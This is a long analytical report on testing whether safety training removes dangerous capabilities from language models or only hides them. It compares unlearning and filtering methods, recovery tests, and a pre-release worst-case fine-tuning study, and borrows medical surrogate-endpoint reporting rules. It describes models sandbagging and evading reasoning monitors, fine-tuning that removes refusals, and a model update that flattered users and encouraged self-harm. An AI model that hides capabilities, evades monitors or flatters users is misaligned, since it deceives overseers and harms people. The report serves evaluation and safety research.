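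The evidence is weaker for a realistic model. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 percent on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as Gemma's original training.

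### Confining knowledge to deletable weights

Developers can also plan for deletion from the start. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, by researchers mostly at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject updates only the reserved weights. During some of the training on other text, the developer switches off the reserved weights, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

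The largest model had 254 million weights and was trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each block of the network for biology. After they deleted these parts, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, the same number as a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model made to unlearn biology with RMU needed 13 million. The model with deletable weights was slightly worse at everything else, which may explain part of its slow recovery. It needed 5 to 6 percent more computing to reach the same general performance.

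Labelling errors matter less with this method than with filtering, because unlabelled biology text still mostly changes the reserved weights. The researchers tested a smaller bilingual model that was meant to lose its Spanish, and left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it, which is 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount.

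The approach grew out of *Gradient Routing* (2024), which removed virology from a model with 0.7 billion weights. A more recent version adds a separate removable module for each subject, so that a developer can switch virology on for a trusted laboratory and off for everyone else. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested this version on models with up to 5 billion weights and found that it resisted recovery about as well as filtering. But they retrained on about 0.5 million tokens, under a twentieth of what the RMU model in the Wikipedia experiment needed for a full recovery. The models and subjects differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but a test this small could miss a good deal of hidden knowledge. Roland and colleagues describe their test as a model of a limited attacker.

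| Study | Method | Model and training data | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering documents | 6.9 billion weights, 550 billion tokens | Under 1% more computing, no loss seen in unrelated abilities |
| Lee and colleagues | Unlearning, then partial distillation | 100 million weights, 2 billion tokens | 60–80% of the computing for retraining |
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | Deletable weights | 254 million weights, 3.7 billion tokens | 5–6% more computing |
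| Roland and colleagues | Removable modules | 800 million weights, 16.2 billion tokens | Nearly matched an ordinary model on general text |

All these methods except partial distillation require pretraining a new model, so they can't fix an existing one. They also appear to work best when started early. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing a subject throughout pretraining, cites Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering suppresses a capability less when the filtering starts late.

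### Do planted cases resemble natural ones?

A test's sensitivity on planted cases applies to real models only if they hide capabilities in a similar way to the planted ones. A password lock is a simple rule that fine-tuning adds to a finished model, and the evidence on refusal training suggests that such additions are easy to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with tiny models of 18 million weights, some of which learned the lock from the start of training. Those models took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, but still fairly few.

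Natural hiding could be harder to undo if it depends on the context in complicated ways, or if the model resists. It could also be easier to spot, because a model that decided for itself when to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model and never had to reason about underperforming. Taylor and colleagues consider both possibilities and conclude that their games can't be used to estimate a detection rate.

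Unlearned models differ from both. RMU scrambles a model's processing whenever a subject comes up, so the model isn't deliberately underperforming. A test that unlocks every password-locked model might therefore miss knowledge that unlearning has hidden. The formerly bilingual model is a closer match for unlearned models, because the researchers knew it had learned Korean and then trained its outputs to look as if it hadn't.

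Natural cases are hard to use because there is usually no password that unlocks the hidden ability. *Propensities Please* (2026) observes that sandbagging is measured against what a model can really do, which may be unknown. One possible source of natural cases is models that their developers have trained to avoid politically censored subjects. Finke and colleagues cite an argument that these make a good testbed because the withheld knowledge is real and nobody planted it.

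A tester without a password could describe the same task to a model in two ways and compare the scores. A higher score under one description would show, as a password would, that the model could do better. But if the model held back equally under both descriptions, the scores would not differ.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning might not catch such a model either. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade these monitors when told to. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

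Models that never learned a subject may be imperfect controls too. An ideal unlearning method would delete only the dangerous knowledge, and the related knowledge it kept would make the dangerous part easier to relearn. A filtered model has usually missed some of that related material, so it may relearn more slowly than a model that had truly forgotten. This made little difference in the Wikipedia experiment, where the model that missed only biology articles caught up after 85 million tokens and the one that also missed medicine, chemistry and the environment caught up after 92 million. But the effect could be larger when deleting a single laboratory technique rather than a whole science, because the model would still know the rest of the subject.

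## What a claim of removal should report, and when hiding is enough

Recovery tests can't yet prove that a capability is gone, but developers still have to decide which models to release. They can at least report their evidence so that others can judge how far to trust it. Medical researchers have written rules for reporting evidence based on surrogate endpoints.

### The 11 items of CONSORT-Surrogate

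CONSORT is a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials. CONSORT-Surrogate, the extension by Manyara and colleagues, has 11 items for trials whose main measure is a surrogate endpoint. Trial investigators, doctors, regulators, patients and others from 30 countries helped choose the items. The checklist covers only what researchers report, so they can follow it without changing a trial's design.

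| What a trial report should state | Counterpart for a claim that training removed a capability |
|---|---|
| That the main measure is a surrogate, and which target outcome it replaces (two items) | The score, and the capability it stands in for |
| Why the researchers used a surrogate, what evidence supports it in this setting, and whether they sized the trial to detect an effect large enough to predict a benefit (three items) | Why a recovery test wasn't the main measure, how well the score predicts recovery for this kind of model and training, and how far it must fall to predict lasting removal |
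| The effect on each part of a combined measure (one item) | Separate figures for knowledge, refusals and filter blocks |
| What the result implies for the target outcome, whether the trial could have detected harms, and how the researchers will confirm the result (three items) | The recovery to expect, the attacks and side effects nobody tested, and a date for the confirming test |
| Whether participants knew that the trial relied on a surrogate, and how others can get the data (two items) | What the developer told users, and whether outside testers can get the model from before and after training |

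A developer can fill in the first row with one sentence. For the model that Che and colleagues trained with RR, the developer could write that accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 70 to 26 percent, and that this score is a proxy for the biology knowledge left in the weights. Readers would then know to ask what connects the score to that knowledge.

The validation evidence matters most, and Manyara and colleagues give a weak and a strong example. Some drug trials used a fall of at least 30 percent in parathyroid hormone as their main measure. Observational studies had linked very high levels of the hormone to deaths and fractures, but no published data showed that such a fall helped patients. By contrast, in 123 trials of blood pressure drugs with 613,815 participants, larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger falls in strokes and deaths. A developer who argues that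 models with low forget accuracy seem ignorant in ordinary use has the weaker kind of evidence. A high trial-level R² across many unlearning runs would be the stronger kind.

Medical researchers often leave this evidence out. An analysis of 626 trials published in 2005 and 2006 found that 109 used a surrogate as their main measure, and only 37 of those reports (34 percent) discussed whether it was valid. The figure may have improved since then, but these trials were published well over a decade after CAST.

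The item on harms is easy to neglect because a surrogate can look good throughout a trial. In the BELLINI trial, the drug venetoclax delayed the progression of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but patients taking it died at a higher rate. The investigators discovered this because they were also recording deaths, and they stopped the trial early. Manyara and colleagues recommend collecting the target outcome even when a trial is too small to give a firm answer about it. For a language model, that would mean running at least one strong recovery test on every version and checking for damage to related knowledge, such as the virology that RMU erased along with the hazardous biology.

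Researchers should also make some of these decisions before they have results. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives nine matching items for a trial's plan. A developer's plan could fix the attacks, the range of learning rates, the computing budget and the score that will count as recovery. Without a plan, a developer can stop after a weak attack fails, as the tests of Booster in *TamperBench* showed.

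A checklist doesn't guarantee compliance. The CONSORT-Surrogate team looked for a trial report that stated whether participants knew about the surrogate, but couldn't find a good example and adapted a passage from a published protocol instead.

### Valid in one setting, invalid in another

Progression-free survival is the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. A treatment's effect on this measure predicted its effect on overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer treated with older chemotherapy, but poorly in metastatic breast cancer, perhaps because patients with metastatic breast cancer often live for years after their cancer progresses, receiving several more treatments. A systematic review that Manyara and colleagues cite found that the measure's validity depended on the treatment, the site of the cancer and its stage.

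Even blood pressure needs new evidence as a surrogate outcome when the treatment changes. One trial used it to judge renal denervation, a procedure that damages nerves around the arteries to the kidneys. Manyara and colleagues note that the evidence for blood pressure as a surrogate comes from drug treatments, and that more is needed to show that lowering it by this procedure also prevents heart attacks and deaths.

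Filtering training data has similarly given different results in different kinds of model. The filtered language models that O'Brien and colleagues built withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) tested filtering in protein models, which are smaller than leading language models and learn mostly from biological data. Filtering reduced the targeted ability and left others largely alone, but the reduction didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning. The institute says developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. Those developers are using what they removed from the data as a surrogate for what an attacker can get from the model, and that surrogate needs validating for each kind of model.

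A developer who relies on validation evidence from another case should say how the two cases differ. For example, we can only guess whether a result from unlearning biology in an 8-billion-parameter chatbot holds for a much larger model that can search the web.

### Accelerated approval

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious illness based on a surrogate measure that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company has to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require that the trial begin before approval.

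Follow-up has been incomplete. An analysis of cancer drug approvals, which Manyara and colleagues cite, found no strong validation evidence behind 56 percent of accelerated approvals and 37 percent of traditional ones. Researchers later analysed overall survival for only 45 percent of the approvals. Of the heart trials with a surrogate as the main measure that three leading journals published between 1990 and 2011, 27 percent led to a later trial of the target outcome. A company that is already selling a drug has little reason to hurry these trials, some of which take years.

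A developer could release a model provisionally in the same way, based on a good refusal rate or a low forget accuracy. The developer would need to commit to a recovery study with named testers and a deadline, and to withdraw the model if the study failed or never appeared. Permission that expires automatically would deal with the delays better than a promise. The random audits of accepted models that Schultzberg recommends could continue after the deadline.

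This works only if the developer can withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. After outsiders found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because people would have kept their copies.

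For open weights, the confirming study has to come before release. This is much less of a burden than in medicine, because fine-tuning a copy takes only days or weeks. Casper and colleagues also suggest releasing a model in stages. A developer might first let outsiders fine-tune the model on the company's own servers, see what they do, and then publish the weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

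OpenAI ran such a study before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI considered two questions in deciding whether to release the models. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model until its biological, chemical or hacking abilities reached the level the company calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

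Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general benchmarks held up. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below "High", and with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

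| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
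| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both at 0 percent | Not compared |

The test with long answers shows why fine-tuning was necessary to reveal the model's ability. The released model scored about zero because it refused the questions, but after fine-tuning it beat the expert baseline of roughly 20 percent.

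Fine-tuning did little to improve the model's hacking. The model had never refused those tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. No other method the researchers tried added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably expose an intruder on a live system.

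OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either area, and the company released it.

OpenAI's study doesn't show whether safety training removed anything, because some of the biology training used WMDP's own questions. The gains therefore mix knowledge the model recovered with knowledge it was taught again. This hardly matters for a release decision, since an attacker can use both recovery and reteaching. A developer can justify publishing weights by showing either that the dangerous capability is gone or that the model isn't dangerous even when someone tries to make it as dangerous as possible. OpenAI did the second, which avoids having to prove that the capability is absent from the weights, but the result still depends on how hard the testers tried.

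Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have tried hard enough. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They doubt that restoring them would have helped much, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had seen roughly twice as much of some biology data. But this comparison is only suggestive because the two models are different.

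OpenAI also didn't fine-tune the other open models, so the comparison errs on the side of caution by making gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. The result for unpublished protocols is harder to dismiss. These protocols came from the experts' own laboratory work and weren't online, so no model could have memorised them, and gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the other open models even before the extra training. The set used for comparison with experts had only 52 questions, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 7 points, so a significant lead is unlikely to be tiny. OpenAI gave more weight to the other tests when it concluded that the release did not substantially advance the frontier.

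The comparison with o3 is informative only if OpenAI was right that o3 fell short of "High", and the company had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology just a month before. Most of the tests are also harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon. Nobody measured whether novices could do more with the model, so the worst-case score is still a surrogate, though a better one than a refusal rate.

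Finally, a comparison with existing models can justify a long series of small steps. If each new open model were 3 points better than the last, none would stand out, but the tenth would be 30 points ahead of the model the series started from. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

### Whether later releases did the same

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. At least one developer, Thinking Machines, has since reported it. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes adversarially fine-tuning versions of the company's Inkling models, on the grounds that refusals are no lasting safeguard once people can customise the weights. Here too, outside testers compared the models with existing open ones. They found no capabilities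 that would meaningfully add to the existing risk or, where safeguards were the relevant comparison, no meaningfully weaker safeguards.

It is hard to say how common such tests have become. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, complains that developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly complains that the decision to release weights depends on the developer's judgement alone.

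The tests matter more as open models improve. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo, which it released with open weights in December, scored 74.2 percent on a software engineering benchmark, compared with 71.2 percent for the closed GPT-6 Astra, though Ergo was far behind on a science benchmark.

### When hiding is enough

Whether a measure is a surrogate depends on what people want from the treatment. Manyara and colleagues cite a trial of vosoritide, a drug that increases growth in children with achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism. Some people in the short-statured community objected that height is not a priority and that the drug should also improve health. Some families in the trial replied that height is valuable in itself because it makes everyday places easier to use.

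A block rate is a poor measure of what is in the weights. But a company that keeps its weights secure may care only about what users can get from the model, and in that case hiding a behaviour can be enough.

Refusals and filters also have advantages. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* argues that a model's capability sets the upper limit of the threat, while its compliance with harmful requests determines how much of that capability a terrorist can use. Developers can test and reduce this compliance between releases, so it is the fairest thing to hold them accountable for. Hiding a capability also keeps it available for legitimate work. A company can lift its filter for a vaccine laboratory more easily than it can restore knowledge it has deleted.

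Above all, a company can repair a hosted service. Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak once a year, and the company takes two weeks to notice and block it. Dangerous answers are available about 4 percent of the time. If the same company had published the weights, the first person to strip out the refusals could share the result, and the answers would be available from then on. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a US government report, likewise says that a company can moderate what passes through its service but can't feasibly reverse the release of weights.

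Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* makes an argument of this kind. The company judged that, before safeguards were applied, the model's chemical and biological capabilities were likely to be "high risk". It released Muse Spark to power its Meta AI assistant because of several layers of protection, including strong refusals. Those protections may justify a hosted release but would not justify publishing the same weights.

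A company that relies on several layers of safeguards should test each one separately. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, had access to versions of OpenAI's model with all the safeguards, without the biological filters, and without any biological safeguards. The version with full safeguards refused every request for help in evading screening, but an early version without the filters rarely refused. The filters were therefore responsible for nearly all the refusals, which a test of the complete service alone would not have shown. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters. Because OpenAI made the update after hearing about the failure on this task, the perfect score is weaker evidence about other tasks than it would have been on the first test.

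The standards of proof for the two kinds of release therefore differ.

| | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer has to show | Users can't get seriously dangerous help through the service | A capable attacker can't get it from the weights |
| Main test | Skilled attacks on the whole service and on each safeguard alone | The strongest available tampering, with web search and other tools |
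| What happens after a failure | The company can block the attack or withdraw the model | Copies stay in circulation |
| When to confirm | Before release and regularly afterwards | Before release |

Some hosted models belong partly in the right-hand column. If customers can fine-tune a model through the company's service, they can tamper with it without having the weights, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A company also needs to know what tampering would recover if its weights might be stolen or it plans to publish them later.

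When a model's weights can be downloaded, refusals still stop casual misuse, but only by people who don't look for an altered copy. Transformer reports that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of open models with their safeguards removed. Resistance to fine-tuning may not delay misuse for long either. Casper and colleagues report that, for safeguards added after pretraining, the greatest resistance independent testers have confirmed is several hundred steps of fine-tuning. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer should therefore report resistance in money and effort as well as steps, and say whether the necessary training data are easy to find.

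### What current rules ask

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, it calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, with methods including fine-tuning, that at least matches what relevant attackers could manage. It also calls for developers to reduce the risk that a model underperforms on purpose. Safeguards should withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model, which is close to the distinction between hosted and downloadable models. But the code sets no minimum sensitivity for a recovery test, so a developer can satisfy it with a test that nobody has tried on a model with a known hidden capability.

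CTC Sentinel reports that a US executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and to develop a classified benchmarking process. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data but also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the scores predict anything.

The UK's AI Security Institute recommends audits with full access to the model, because testers who can only send prompts can't assess what someone could do by modifying it. Such access would also let auditors compare the model before and after safety training, which few outsiders can do now.
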